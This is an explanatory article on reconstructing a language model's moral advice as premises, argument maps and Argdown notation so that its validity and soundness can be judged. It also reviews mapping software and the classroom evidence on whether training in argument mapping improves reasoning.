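# Reconstructing a language model's moral justification as premises and argument maps to judge whether it is sound

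## What does reconstructing a moral argument let a reviewer check?

Philosophers use argument reconstruction to examine reasoning. They take a passage of prose, identify the writer's main claim and the reasons given for it, add what the writer left unsaid, and set out the result as a numbered list or a diagram. A reader can then check whether each reason is true and, separately, whether the reasons together would establish the claim. Philosophy teachers train students to do this with essays and newspaper columns. The method applies equally to moral advice from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because that advice usually comes with reasons.

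Many people ask for this kind of advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a random sample of a million conversations, narrowed to about 639,000 from distinct users. Roughly 6% of those users asked what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of nine topics and not among the four largest, but a question filed under relationships or parenting can easily raise moral issues too.

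### The parts of an argument

Suppose a woman learns that her sister's fiancé is hiding a large debt and asks a model whether to tell her sister. The model replies that she should, because her sister is about to marry into a debt he has kept from her.

That reply contains an argument, which is a set of statements in which some, the premises, serve as reasons for another, the conclusion. The premise is that the woman's sister is about to take on a debt without knowing it, and the conclusion is that the woman should tell her. This is a moral argument under the definition in a student summary from Oxford University Press, which requires the conclusion to be a moral statement, meaning a statement that an action is right or wrong, or that a person or motive is good or bad.

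A reconstruction of it could run:

1. The woman knows that her sister is about to take on a debt that someone has hidden from the sister.
2. [Anyone who knows that a person is about to take on a debt hidden from that person should tell that person about it.]
3. Therefore, the woman should tell her sister about the debt.

The square brackets mark an implicit premise, which the text does not state and the reconstructor (the person or program writing the list) adds. The reviewer is whoever judges the finished list.

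An argument map diagrams the same material, with claims in boxes and lines showing support or attack. Here the boxes for the hidden debt and the duty to tell would share one line to the conclusion, because neither supports it without the other. If the model had added that the sister once asked to be warned about such things, that claim would get its own line. A box reading "the fiancé told you in confidence" would have an attack line to the conclusion.

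### Valid, sound and cogent

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Everyday English uses the word as general praise ("a valid point"), but logicians mean something much narrower, and a valid argument can be absurd:

- It is wrong to kick for fun anything that feels pain.
- Footballs feel pain.
- Therefore, it is wrong to kick footballs for fun.

If footballs did feel pain, the conclusion would follow. They don't, so the argument is valid and has a false premise.

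The opposite case is easier to miss:

- Every cruel act is wrong.
- Beating a dog for fun is wrong.
- Therefore, beating a dog for fun is cruel.

All three statements are true, but the argument is invalid. Replacing "beating a dog for fun" with "stealing a library book" keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false, so the premises don't guarantee the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an argument of the same form: all popes reside at the Vatican, John Paul II resides there, so he is a pope. A Swiss Guard could also reside there without being a pope.

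A sound argument is valid and has premises that are all true. "Hurting an animal purely for fun is wrong; dogs are animals; so hurting a dog purely for fun is wrong" is sound for anyone who grants that the moral premise is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* notes that it is unclear whether moral claims can be true or false, and that in practice people accept such a premise to the extent that they find it reasonable. A reviewer who calls a moral argument sound is therefore taking some kind of moral position.

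Many good arguments support their conclusion without guaranteeing it. "You promised to drive your neighbour to the hospital on Friday, so you should drive him" gives a strong reason, but the conclusion could be false if your own child falls ill on Friday morning. Good arguments of this kind are called cogent. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) takes its definition of cogency from the philosopher Trudy Govier, who requires that the premises be acceptable, be relevant to the conclusion, and together give sufficient reason for it. Sufficiency is the hardest condition to meet, because irrelevant premises cannot contribute to it, and premises that are both acceptable and relevant may still give too little reason for the conclusion.

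### Why the moral claim goes missing

The model's reply about the debt contained a fact and a verdict, but no principle about when people ought to reveal what they know. Moral arguments in prose usually leave out such principles. Brun and Betz, in *Analysing practical argumentation*, attribute this to ordinary communication, which is efficient because speakers omit what they expect listeners to fill in.

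Leaving a claim unstated is often harmless, but it may be the one that people would dispute if they saw it written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a case from a 2002 New Hampshire newspaper, in which a Humane Society co-ordinator supported a prison sentence for a man who had organised dog fights. She said that the minor penalties usual for such an offence would not deter enough. To reach her conclusion, a reconstructor has to add the factual claim that prison would deter better and the moral claim that penalties ought to deter. Someone who thinks that punishment should repair the harm done, whatever its effect on other offenders, can accept everything the co-ordinator said and still reject her argument, because they reject the unstated moral claim.

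(Whether the reconstructor must always add a general principle of this kind is a disputed question.)

### What the list adds to an ordinary reading

Once the debt argument is in numbered form, a reviewer can check each premise separately. The factual premise is that the sister is about to take on the debt. This may well be false, because in many places marriage does not make one spouse liable for what the other borrowed beforehand. A sympathetic reader of the original reply would probably have missed this. The reviewer can test the moral premise by looking for counterexamples. A bank clerk who learns of the debt at work also knows about it, but most people would not say that the clerk should call the sister, so the premise is too broad as written.

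Reconstruction shows a reviewer which premises to check, but usually not whether they are true. According to Brun and Betz, that is generally a matter for observation, science or ethics, and analysing the argument can settle it only in special cases, such as when premises contradict one another.

A reviewer can separately check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and there is good evidence that people judge this badly when they rely on their impressions. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people to judge the validity of syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. When an invalid syllogism had a believable conclusion, participants wrongly called it valid about 90% of the time. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* reviews research which found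 that people also rate everyday arguments more highly when they already agree with the claim.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of models' moral reasoning, some of which contained errors. Their trust was more closely related to whether they agreed with the verdict than to whether they spotted the errors, and they missed omissions more often than contradictions or fabricated content. The omissions were not necessarily missing moral principles, but a reader who tends to overlook gaps will probably have trouble noticing a missing principle too.

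A numbered list lets a reviewer test whether an argument is valid, but it may not keep them from judging the argument by its conclusion. Evans's participants did so even though their arguments were already laid out premise by premise. To run the test, the reviewer can replace the subject matter with letters or with another subject, as with the library book above, and look for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. One such case proves the argument invalid. Proving it valid requires a general demonstration that no such case could exist, which a computer can supply for simple forms.

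A language model acting as reviewer may do better than a person here, depending on the model. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models on 160 syllogisms. In roughly half of these, logic conflicted with common sense. The best models scored less than 2 percentage points lower on those than on the rest, but the gap reached 46.9 points in weaker models. Syllogisms are much shorter and cleaner than moral advice, so the best models' result may not fully carry over.

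### Judging the argument and judging the advice

A flaw in one argument for a conclusion is not a reason to reject the conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If a reviewer finds the model's argument unsound, there may still be better reasons for the same advice. Suppose the reviewer decides that the debt argument is unsound because the sister would not be liable or because the principle is too broad. Perhaps the woman should still speak up, because a person would want to know about the deceit itself before marrying, whoever ends up paying.

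A sound argument always has a true conclusion, so a reviewer who could show that the argument is sound would also have shown that the advice is right. But the moral premise is often about as controversial as the advice it supports. Anyone inclined to think the woman should stay out of it will also doubt that people have a duty to reveal hidden debts.

A reviewer's opinion of the conclusion still matters, because if a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false. Philosophers regularly reject premises this way. Brun and Betz reconstruct an example from the economist John Harsanyi, who was attacking the principle that one should always choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, the principle requires staying in New York, because the flight to Chicago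 might crash. Harsanyi thought this was plainly irrational and rejected the principle. He was right to count his low opinion of the conclusion against a premise, but that opinion had no bearing on whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Believing a conclusion tends to distort a reviewer's judgment of whether it follows.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a language model can produce better arguments without reaching better verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to argue better about moral dilemmas taken from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments for each dilemma, compared them in pairs, and earned a reward for the ones it judged best. On a separate collection of arguments, it chose the one that human raters preferred in 78.5% of the pairs where it gave the same answer in both orders of presentation.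 After training, the model was more decisive, and on difficult dilemmas it reversed its verdict less often when the options changed places (6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%). But its moral judgment did not improve. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story.

"Validity" in that paper's title means roughly that a judgment is right, not that an argument is logically valid. The reward also went to arguments that seemed good to the model, and a judge of that size tended to favour rhetoric. The result is therefore evidence against the hope that better-looking arguments come with better verdicts, but weaker evidence about soundness. A small legal study, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), found a similar result. In cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the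 quality of a model's reasoning carried almost no information about whether its predicted outcome matched the court's.

Henselmans and colleagues score how well a model can defend whatever verdict it reaches, but they don't score the verdict itself, so a defence from consequences and a defence from duty can both do well. Two arguments for contradictory conclusions might therefore both earn high marks, although at most one could be sound.

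### Someone has to write the list

The discussion so far has taken the numbered list as given. But the list is a reconstruction that somebody had to write, and the reviewer tests it rather than the model's paragraph directly.

*Argument in the College*, a manual for student writers by Muhlnickel and Tillman, shows how differently two competent writers can reconstruct the same passage. The passage is a four-sentence argument against abortion that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson set out in order to attack it. One reconstruction keeps the passage's central comparison, that a person's right to life outweighs the mother's right to decide about her own body, and concludes that abortion is immoral. The other, written by one of the manual's two authors, leaves out the mother's right. It starts from the right to life, adds the premise that whoever has this right should not be killed, and concludes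 that a fetus should not be killed. A critic who thinks the mother's right is weightier can attack the comparison in the first reconstruction, but in the second must find fault with a premise that does not mention her. Muhlnickel and Tillman comment that many passages have no single correct reconstruction, although some reconstructions are better than others.

Brun and Betz agree that reconstruction is partly creative and that several reconstructions of an argument may be defensible. Even whether a premise is missing is a matter of judgment, and *The Problem of Missing Premises* separates that question from what the missing premise is. In the debt case, if the reconstructor had written "sisters should warn each other about hidden debts", the bank clerk example would not have refuted the principle. The reviewer would then have had one fewer objection, even though the model's reply was the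 same.

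## How is a paragraph of moral reasoning turned into premises and a map?

Philosophy courses teach reconstruction as a series of steps, though the order varies. Brun and Betz describe four basic operations that make up most of the work. The reconstructor deletes whatever does not contribute to the argument, rewrites unclear statements, puts the premises and conclusion into a standard order, and adds what is missing. One pass is rarely enough, because a later step often gives a reason to redo an earlier one.

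The example below is a constructed paragraph, not the output of any actual model. Imagine that a user has found out that her brother-in-law is cheating on her sister, and that a model gives her this advice:

> You should tell your sister about her husband's affair. She would want to know, and keeping silent would be a way of deceiving her.

### Finding the conclusion and the reasons

Brun and Betz recommend finding the conclusion first and then searching for premises that would support it. Words like "therefore" and "because" help, but the model's paragraph has none, and they can also mislead. Martin Davies, Ashley Barnett and Tim van Gelder, in a chapter of Blair's collection *Studies in Critical Thinking* (2021), give the example of someone who said she was hungry, "so that is why you can see her eating a sandwich now". The "so" introduces an explanation of something everyone can already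 see, not an argument for it. They advise asking what the point of the passage is. In the model's paragraph, the point is that the user should tell her sister, and the two clauses that follow are reasons for it.

If the model had written "Tell your sister", the reconstructor would have had to rewrite it as a statement, because an order cannot be true or false. In *A Brief Guide to Argument Mapping*, for example, Dasgupta (2018) rewrites "Don't eat meat!" as "It's wrong to eat meat".

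The constructed paragraph contains nothing to delete. A real reply might well open with sympathy and close with an offer to help plan the conversation, and both could be deleted. It is harder to decide what to delete when a sentence looks like a reason. Dasgupta imagines a dinner guest who says that eating meat is wrong because it causes unnecessary suffering and causing unnecessary suffering is wrong. The guest adds that there is far too much unnecessary suffering in the world already. This last remark sounds like a premise, but Dasgupta leaves it off the map because the other two premises support the conclusion without it.

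### Restating each reason as one claim

Every line of a reconstruction should be a full sentence that a reader can understand without reading the others. In the sister paragraph, "she" becomes "your sister" and "to know" becomes "to know about her husband's affair". The reconstructor also uses the same word for the same thing, so an "affair" in one line does not become "infidelity" in the next.

Each line should also make only one claim. If "eating meat causes animal pain and it's wrong to cause animal pain" sits in a single box, Dasgupta points out, a critic who rejects only half of it has nothing to point to. The second sentence of the sister paragraph therefore needs two lines:

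- Your sister would want to know about her husband's affair.
- Keeping silent about the affair would be a way of deceiving your sister.

The reconstructor must now decide whether these are joint reasons, which support the conclusion only together, or separate reasons, which each support it alone. Davies and colleagues suggest asking whether the conclusion could still follow if one of the claims were missing or false. Here, the sister's wish to know would still be a reason to tell her if silence did not count as deceiving her, and silence might still deceive her even if she would rather not know. So the two reasons look separate, although another reconstructor could say that silence is deceptive only because she would want to know, and map her wish to know as a reason for the claim that silence deceives her.

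Sometimes, too, only one of two premises depends on the other. In an example from the same chapter, someone gives two reasons for a holiday in Rome: they could visit relatives there, and the visit is overdue. The first reason gives some support by itself, but the second gives none unless the relatives can be visited in Rome. Davies and colleagues treat the two reasons as joint.

### Adding what the text leaves out

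Like the debt argument, this one lacks a principle connecting the facts to the advice. Davies and colleagues teach two rules for finding what is missing.

Under the Rabbit Rule, every important term in the conclusion must appear in a premise, so that the conclusion isn't pulled from nowhere like a rabbit out of a hat. "You should tell" is in the conclusion but not in the premise "Your sister would want to know about her husband's affair", so the missing premise must contain it. Under the Holding Hands Rule, a term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion must also appear in another premise. "Would want to know" is in the stated premise but not in the conclusion, so the missing premise must connect what the sister would want to know with what the user should tell her.

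These rules leave open how general the premise should be. Brun and Betz suggest starting with the narrowest candidate, the linking conditional, which has the form "if the stated premise is true, so is the conclusion." An example is "If your sister would want to know about her husband's affair, you should tell her about it." Adding this premise makes the argument valid but does little more than repeat it. Brun and Betz sometimes prefer a more general premise. When they reconstruct Harsanyi's argument about the two jobs, they reject a conditional that mentions only New York and Chicago, because it is implausible as a statement of the principle Harsanyi was attacking.

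A much broader premise, "You should tell your sister anything about her marriage that she would want to know," would oblige you to tell her what her husband has planned for their anniversary if she wanted to know. Brun and Betz require an added premise to be one that a defender of the argument could accept, and hardly anyone giving this advice would accept a duty to spoil surprises. If no acceptable premise closes the gap, the reconstructor should conclude that the argument is weak.

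A premise in between seems to work here: "You should tell your sister about any betrayal by her husband that she would want to know about." A reconstructor who wants the argument to be valid by its form alone can add the premise that the affair is a betrayal. Without that premise, the argument is still what Brun and Betz call materially valid, because its validity depends partly on the meanings of its words, and betrayal is more or less part of what "affair" means in this paragraph.

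The second stated reason needs two added premises. "Deceiving" appears only once, so the reconstructor adds "You should not deceive your sister." Together with the stated reason, this implies "You should not keep silent," which is an intermediate conclusion, meaning that it follows from some premises and then serves as a premise itself. The final conclusion is about telling, so the reconstructor also adds the premise that not telling the sister would be keeping silent.

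### The full reconstruction

Square brackets again mark what the reconstructor added.

1. Your sister would want to know about her husband's affair. *(stated)*
2. [You should tell your sister about any betrayal by her husband that she would want to know about.] *(added)*
3. Therefore, you should tell your sister about her husband's affair. *(stated; from 1 and 2)*
4. Keeping silent about the affair would be a way of deceiving your sister. *(stated)*
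5. [You should not deceive your sister.] *(added)*
6. [Therefore, you should not keep silent about the affair.] *(added; intermediate conclusion from 4 and 5)*
7. [Not telling your sister about the affair would be keeping silent about it.] *(added)*
8. Therefore, you should tell your sister about her husband's affair. *(stated; from 6 and 7, and the same claim as 3)*

Of the five premises, the model stated two and the reconstructor wrote three, including both of the moral ones.

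The last step is to compare the list with the text and revise it. This includes checking whether any word changes its meaning between lines. Brun and Betz discuss a passage in which the philosopher Peter Singer says that an animal either "is like us" or is not, and they point out that the argument works only if the likeness is of the same kind each time. In the sister argument, the word that could shift is "deceiving". In a strict sense, deceiving someone means actively misleading her, but in a looser sense it includes letting her go on believing something false. Premise 4 is plausible in the looser sense, while premise 5 is most plausible in the strict one. If the meaning shifts between them, line 6 does not follow.

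So the reconstructor has to use one sense in both premises, and either choice creates a problem. In the strict sense, premise 4 is doubtful because the user has told no lies. In the looser sense, premise 5 requires her to correct every false belief her sister holds, or at least every one she knows of. The intended sense is unclear from the paragraph. The list above keeps the model's own word to stay closest to the text, but a careful reconstructor would note the ambiguity.

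Longer replies need sorting before their arguments can be reconstructed. The University of Idaho's *Argument Reconstruction By the Numbers* tells students to write down the relevant claims, divide them into reasons and conclusions, and group them with one conclusion per group. A claim can be the conclusion of one group and a reason in another. Brun and Betz likewise suggest sketching how the arguments relate before working out any of them in detail, and expect the detailed work to change the sketch.

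### Drawing the map

On a map in the usual classroom style, lines 3 and 8 share one box at the top because both state the conclusion that the user should tell her sister. Boxes 1 and 2 sit side by side below it and share one green line up to it, because they are joint reasons. Boxes 6 and 7 share another green line to the conclusion, and boxes 4 and 5 share a line up to box 6.

The two green lines to the conclusion represent separate reasons. If premise 2 is false, the reviewer can cross out the whole left-hand branch without affecting the argument from deception. This independence is easy to miss in prose. According to Davies and colleagues, students tend to count the mistakes on each side of a debate and decide against the side that made more.

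Davies and colleagues also advise putting more abstract claims higher in the map. That suits a chain of evidence but does not fit moral arguments very well. For example, "You should not deceive your sister" is more abstract than the advice about the affair but belongs below it.

**An objection to a premise.** Premise 7 is open to objection because the user could go to the husband and insist that he confess. She would then have neither told her sister nor exactly kept silent. On the map, this objection is a box with a red line to box 7. It damages only the argument from deception, and someone who raises it may still think that the user should tell her sister because her sister would want to know. Dasgupta warns against attaching this kind of objection to the conclusion, since the critic would then appear to reject the advice itself. A supporter of the argument could reply that the husband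 has already had a year to confess, and this rebuttal would go below the objection.

**An objection to the step.** Suppose someone objects that the sister already knows, so her wanting to know is no longer much of a reason to tell her. This person can accept that she would want to know, and isn't claiming that telling her would be wrong. Following the philosopher John Pollock, many writers call this an undercutting objection, or an undercut, because it targets the step from the premise to the conclusion.

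An undercut makes good sense as an objection to the model's own words, which go straight from "she would want to know" to "you should tell her", but less sense as an objection to the reconstruction, because anyone who accepts premises 1 and 2 is committed to the conclusion. The objector has to attack premise 2 instead, by arguing that it should not cover betrayals the sister already knows about. Brun and Betz prefer to treat all undercuts this way. They add the general premise, make the argument valid, and let critics attack the premise. This gives a reviewer a definite claim to assess, but the reconstructor chose its wording, as with the principle in the debt argument.

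### The same argument in Argdown

Argdown is a notation for writing arguments as plain text, which a program then turns into a map. The sister argument, with the objection to premise 7, looks like this:

```
[Tell her]: You should tell your sister about her husband's affair.

<Wants to know>

(1) Your sister would want to know about her husband's affair.
(2) You should tell your sister about any betrayal by her
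    husband that she would want to know about. #added
----
(3) [Tell her]

<Deception>

(1) Keeping silent about the affair would be a way of
    deceiving your sister.
(2) You should not deceive your sister. #added
----
(3) You should not keep silent about the affair. #added
(4) Not telling your sister about the affair would be
    keeping silent about it. #added
    <- <Confession>: You could insist that her husband tell her.
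----
(5) [Tell her]
```

Angle brackets hold the title of an argument, and the row of hyphens stands for "therefore". Numbering starts again with each argument, so premise 7 of the earlier list is now line 4 of "Deception". Square brackets hold the title of a statement here, so a hashtag marks the added premises, which are in square brackets in the numbered list.

An undercut goes directly below the row of hyphens:

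```
<As the model put it>

(1) Your sister would want to know about her husband's affair.
----
    <_ <Already knows>: Your sister already knows about it.
(2) [Tell her]
```

Unlike a classroom map, the resulting map normally shows each argument as a single box, with its premises hidden unless the user changes the settings. The first block of text would give a box for "Tell her", green arrows to it from "Wants to know" and "Deception", and a red arrow from "Confession" to "Deception". Undercuts get purple arrows, as Argdown's *Elements of an argument map* explains. A map like this is good for seeing how a whole debate fits together, but a reviewer who wants to check individual premises has to go back to the text or change the settings.

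### What each tool makes the user decide

Argument diagrams are much older than the software. Davies and colleagues trace them to Richard Whately's logic textbook of 1826, but the version that became standard in teaching came from Monroe Beardsley, who in 1950 numbered the statements and drew arrows between the numbers. In 1958 Stephen Toulmin separated out the "warrant", the claim that justifies the step from the evidence to the conclusion. In his terms, premise 2 would be a warrant and "unless she already knows" would be a rebuttal. Stephen Thomas introduced joint premises in 1973. In 1976 Michael Scriven published a procedure for students that is close to the one above. It labels hidden assumptions with letters to distinguish them from the numbered statements.

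None of the common tools can check whether a premise is true or faithful to the text. They differ mainly in which decisions they let a user put off.

Rationale, which van Gelder developed, and MindMup, a web program with an argument-mapping mode, are the usual classroom choices. In both, users must place each added premise beside an existing one or on its own line, so they have to decide whether reasons are joint or separate. They can more easily skip adding the missing premises. Reasoning Lab's *One minute mapper* (2013), a guide to Rationale-type maps, distinguishes rough "Reasoning" maps, which can stay simple, from "Analysis" maps, which also spell out the important co-premises. A rough map of the sister paragraph could include only the model's three claims and omit both moral premises.

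Argdown treats two sentences as the same claim only if the user gives them the same title, as with "Tell her" above. Identical wording is not enough, because "he is the best player" can be about different players. Argdown's *The Syntax* describes two modes. In the default loose mode, a plus sign between two statements means that one supports the other, and a minus sign means that one attacks the other. In strict mode, a plus sign means that one logically entails the other, and a minus sign means that they cannot both be true. Users of strict mode therefore have to distinguish contradicting a claim from giving a reason against it. The program does not check whether a conclusion follows, and it accepts relations that contradict one another.

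OVA (Online Visualisation of Argument), a tool from the research group ARG-tech, shows the source text next to the diagram, which makes it easier to compare a reconstruction with the original (ARG-tech, *OVA+* guide). Users can also label a step with an argumentation scheme, a common pattern of everyday reasoning that comes with critical questions for testing it. For example, the step from "silence would be deceiving her" to "you should not keep silent" might count as an argument from classification, and an obvious question is whether silence really is a form of deception. ARG-tech's *OVA Version 2.0 Released* (2015) also mentions schemes for conflicts between claims.

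AGORA-net, which the philosopher Michael Hoffmann developed at Georgia Tech, enforces validity most strictly. The user chooses a valid form of argument, and the software supplies the premise needed to complete it. The user therefore cannot leave a gap like the one in the sister paragraph, but the added premise may say only that if the stated reasons are true, the conclusion is too.

At the other extreme, users of Kialo, a website for public debates, attach each claim to another as a pro or a con, so the sister paragraph would become a thesis with two pros below it. The moral premises would not appear in the map unless somebody posted them as further claims. A critic who rejects the duty to tell would probably post a con under "She would want to know", even while agreeing that she would. Brun and Betz similarly complain that ordinary pro and con lists do not show what an item supports or which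 assumptions it needs. Such lists also tempt people to count the items on each side, although one good reason may outweigh a dozen poor ones.

Argdown shows the clearest signs of recent maintenance: version 2.0 came out in December 2025. Its code repository is open, and it has funding from the DebateLab at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. MindMup includes argument mapping, and Elga (2023) announced in *Getting started with argument visualization* that all Princeton students had access to a paid tier of the program. OVA3 is free software, but ARG-tech last modified its page for the tool in December 2022. Rationale requires a subscription and now belongs to a Dutch company, Kritisch Denken. It is less clear how actively Rationale, AGORA-net and Kialo are maintained. Argdown also suits reviewers who want to keep their reconstructions for years, because its files are plain text and can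 be read without the program.

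## Does training in argument mapping make people better at analysing arguments?

Students who spend a semester mapping arguments usually do better on reasoning tests at the end than at the beginning. In studies with a comparison group, they also tend to improve more than students without such training. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the maps, because a mapping course also includes a lot of practice and feedback, and the course's teachers have often measured the gains themselves.

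### Scores on reasoning tests

In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) followed 105 first-year students at Princeton University through a 12-week seminar on argument mapping. In class, the students worked in groups of two or three on excerpts from philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". For homework, they spent about five and a half hours a week mapping further texts, and the instructors gave them written corrections.

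At the start and end of the semester, the students answered Logical Reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. These are multiple-choice questions about short arguments. A control group of 56 other Princeton first-years took the same tests. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the control students about 0.5 more.

Cullen and colleagues report this as an effect size of 0.71, which means a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Cullen and colleagues used the standard deviation of the students' improvements, but most other studies of mapping use that of the test scores, which would make the Princeton effect size only about 0.5. It falls to a little under 0.4 after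 an adjustment for starting scores, because the control students began 1.5 questions ahead and low scorers tended to gain more.

The researchers could not assign students to the seminar at random, so they looked for control students who had wanted to take it but had not got a place. This was a sensible substitute because it made the two groups more alike in enthusiasm. However, students had to apply for the seminar, and those who got in may have differed from those who didn't.

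Studies of an earlier course at the University of Melbourne found larger gains but had no control group. The main one, *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming, 2004), tested 232 students before and after a semester of exercises in Reason!Able, the forerunner of Rationale. Their average score on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions, rose from 18.8 to 22.4, or 0.80 standard deviations. Based on other studies, van Gelder and his colleagues estimated that students would have gained about 0.3 standard deviations in a semester anyway, which leaves 0.5 for the training.

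Van Gelder had designed the course and its software and had been its only teacher, so his enthusiasm could have explained the results. Charles Twardy, a sceptic from Monash University, took over the lectures partly to test this. His paper *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* reports a gain of 0.72 in his class of about 135 students, even though he was new to the material and thought he had taught the first half of the course poorly. So the results did not depend on van Gelder lecturing, but he still ran two of the nine discussion groups, and the students used his exercises and software.

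The California test is a weak point in the Melbourne evidence. Cullen and colleagues point out that its two versions share some identical or nearly identical questions, and that its questions do not measure a single ability consistently. They also cite research in which students took both the California test and the LSAT after training, and the effects on the LSAT were a third as large. This makes the Princeton result more impressive, but also somewhat of an outlier.

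### Scores on the analysis itself

A multiple-choice test gives only indirect evidence of whether someone can reconstruct an argument. In 2004, students in Carnegie Mellon University's introductory philosophy course took a more direct test. They read arguments of a few sentences each. For each one, they wrote down the conclusion and premises, said whether the premises were joint reasons, separate reasons or links in a chain, and judged whether the argument was good and why.

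Over two semesters, 103 students in four sections of the course learned to draw argument diagrams and did their homework by hand. Another 166 students in five sections learned more traditional ways to analyse arguments, such as paraphrasing them and listing the premises. In each semester, the average score rose by 22 percentage points in the diagramming group and by 18 in the other. The difference was statistically significant after adjustment for starting scores, but small (roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations).

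This comparison is fairer to the alternatives than the Princeton one because the other students were also learning to analyse arguments. That probably explains why the effect is smaller, as the other students gained most of what the diagramming students did.

Even the small difference may not be due to the diagrams. No instructor taught both ways, so the diagramming sections may have had better teachers. In the first semester, the diagramming section also took the second test as part of its final exam, while two of the three other sections took it on the last day of classes and may have tried less hard. In the second semester, everyone took it on the last day and the gap was about the same, so the timing probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

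Two people used an answer key to mark each answer right or wrong, but they did not always agree. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters after correcting for chance, ranged from 0.55 to 0.76 across the four tests. In each pair, one marker was consistently stricter where the key left room for interpretation. Students also earned no marks for supplying an implicit premise, which is often the most important part of reconstructing moral advice.

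*Using Argument Diagrams to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, an earlier report on teaching at Carnegie Mellon, found that students who could construct diagrams improved more than the rest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because students who can draw correct diagrams may be the ones who would have improved under any method.

Two other studies looked at students' writing. Cullen and colleagues compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays by 44 students from a large lecture course, all on the same readings. A grader who did not know who had written each essay judged that the seminar students presented the arguments more accurately (an effect size of 0.74) and seemed to understand them better (0.97). Of the classroom results, this one comes closest to measuring whether people can give a faithful account of a difficult text. But it rests on one class and one grader, and no essays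 were collected before the seminar to check whether the two groups started out equal. *Improving First-Year Writing Using Argument Diagramming* (2015) also found a significant benefit for argumentative writing in a first-year college course. Writing a good argument is a different task from reconstructing somebody else's, though the skills presumably overlap.

### Is it the maps or the practice?

The Princeton instructors planned for students to spend at least ten hours a week analysing arguments, including class time, while the control students had no training in argument analysis. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore cannot separate the effect of the maps from the effect of an intensive course with a lot of feedback. Three of the four researchers had also taught the seminar, according to a comment by Cullen on Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Mapping an Argument*. This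 could have biased the results, although the LSAT has a fixed answer key and the essay grader did not know the hypothesis.

Some evidence suggests that practice matters. Reason!Able recorded how long each Melbourne student spent using it, and students who spent longer gained more. The correlation was 0.31, so practice time accounted for about a tenth of the variation in gains. The true effect of practice could be smaller, because keen students may both practise more and learn more from each hour. It could also be larger, because recorded time was an imperfect measure of useful practice. Harrell, at Carnegie Mellon, similarly reports in *Teaching Argument Analysis and Representation with an Online Course* that students gained more when they had more, and more varied, diagramming exercises.

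Van Gelder thinks practice matters most. Other people who tested the Melbourne method usually failed to get the same gains, and van Gelder (2006), in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, blamed them for leaving out an essential part of it, such as the large amount of practice. He may be right, but if mapping works only with that much practice, a reviewer who spends an afternoon learning to use MindMup should not expect much improvement.

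To find out what the maps add, researchers need to compare them with another format that students practise equally. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* describes a trial along these lines with 81 psychology students. Over eight weeks, one group learned mapping, another learned to write hierarchical outlines, and a third was the control group. Afterwards, the mapping group scored higher than the control group on evaluation and inductive reasoning, and the outlining group scored higher than the control group on analysis and inductive reasoning. So students can gain something from laying out an argument in text, which is encouraging for the use of numbered premises.

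### How good is the "twice as effective" claim?

Advocates of argument mapping sometimes make much stronger claims, such as Surovell's (2023) in *Argumentation.io* that it is "about twice as effective" as other methods at improving students' critical thinking. Such claims rest on comparing averages from different sets of studies.

*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies, many of them unpublished, of one-semester courses in argument mapping. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations, and it was 0.85 in the 15 most intensive courses. Van Gelder compared this with 0.34 for college teaching of critical thinking in general, from a separate meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues.

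The 26 studies tested students before and after a course, so their average gain includes whatever the students would have gained without the course. Van Gelder subtracted only 0.11 for this, but in 2004 he and his co-authors had allowed 0.3. With the 2004 figure, the benefit of mapping drops from about 0.6 to 0.4.

*Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023) reports that, in a later meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, the average effect of teaching critical thinking was 0.39 in studies that tested a single group before and after, 0.33 in studies with a comparison group but no random assignment, and 0.30 in true experiments. If mapping studies follow the same pattern, their design explains only a small part of the gap between 0.7 and 0.34. But the mapping courses also differed from the others in how much homework they set and how skilled their instructors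 were, and many used the California test, on which effects seem to be large. Mapping may be better than other methods, but the evidence is not good enough to say that it is twice as good.

A large randomised trial could settle much of this. Van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had run one, partly because it is hard to set up two versions of a course that differ only in the use of maps. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of research on argument visualisation, found that robust evidence was still scarce.

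### Mapping with help from ChatGPT

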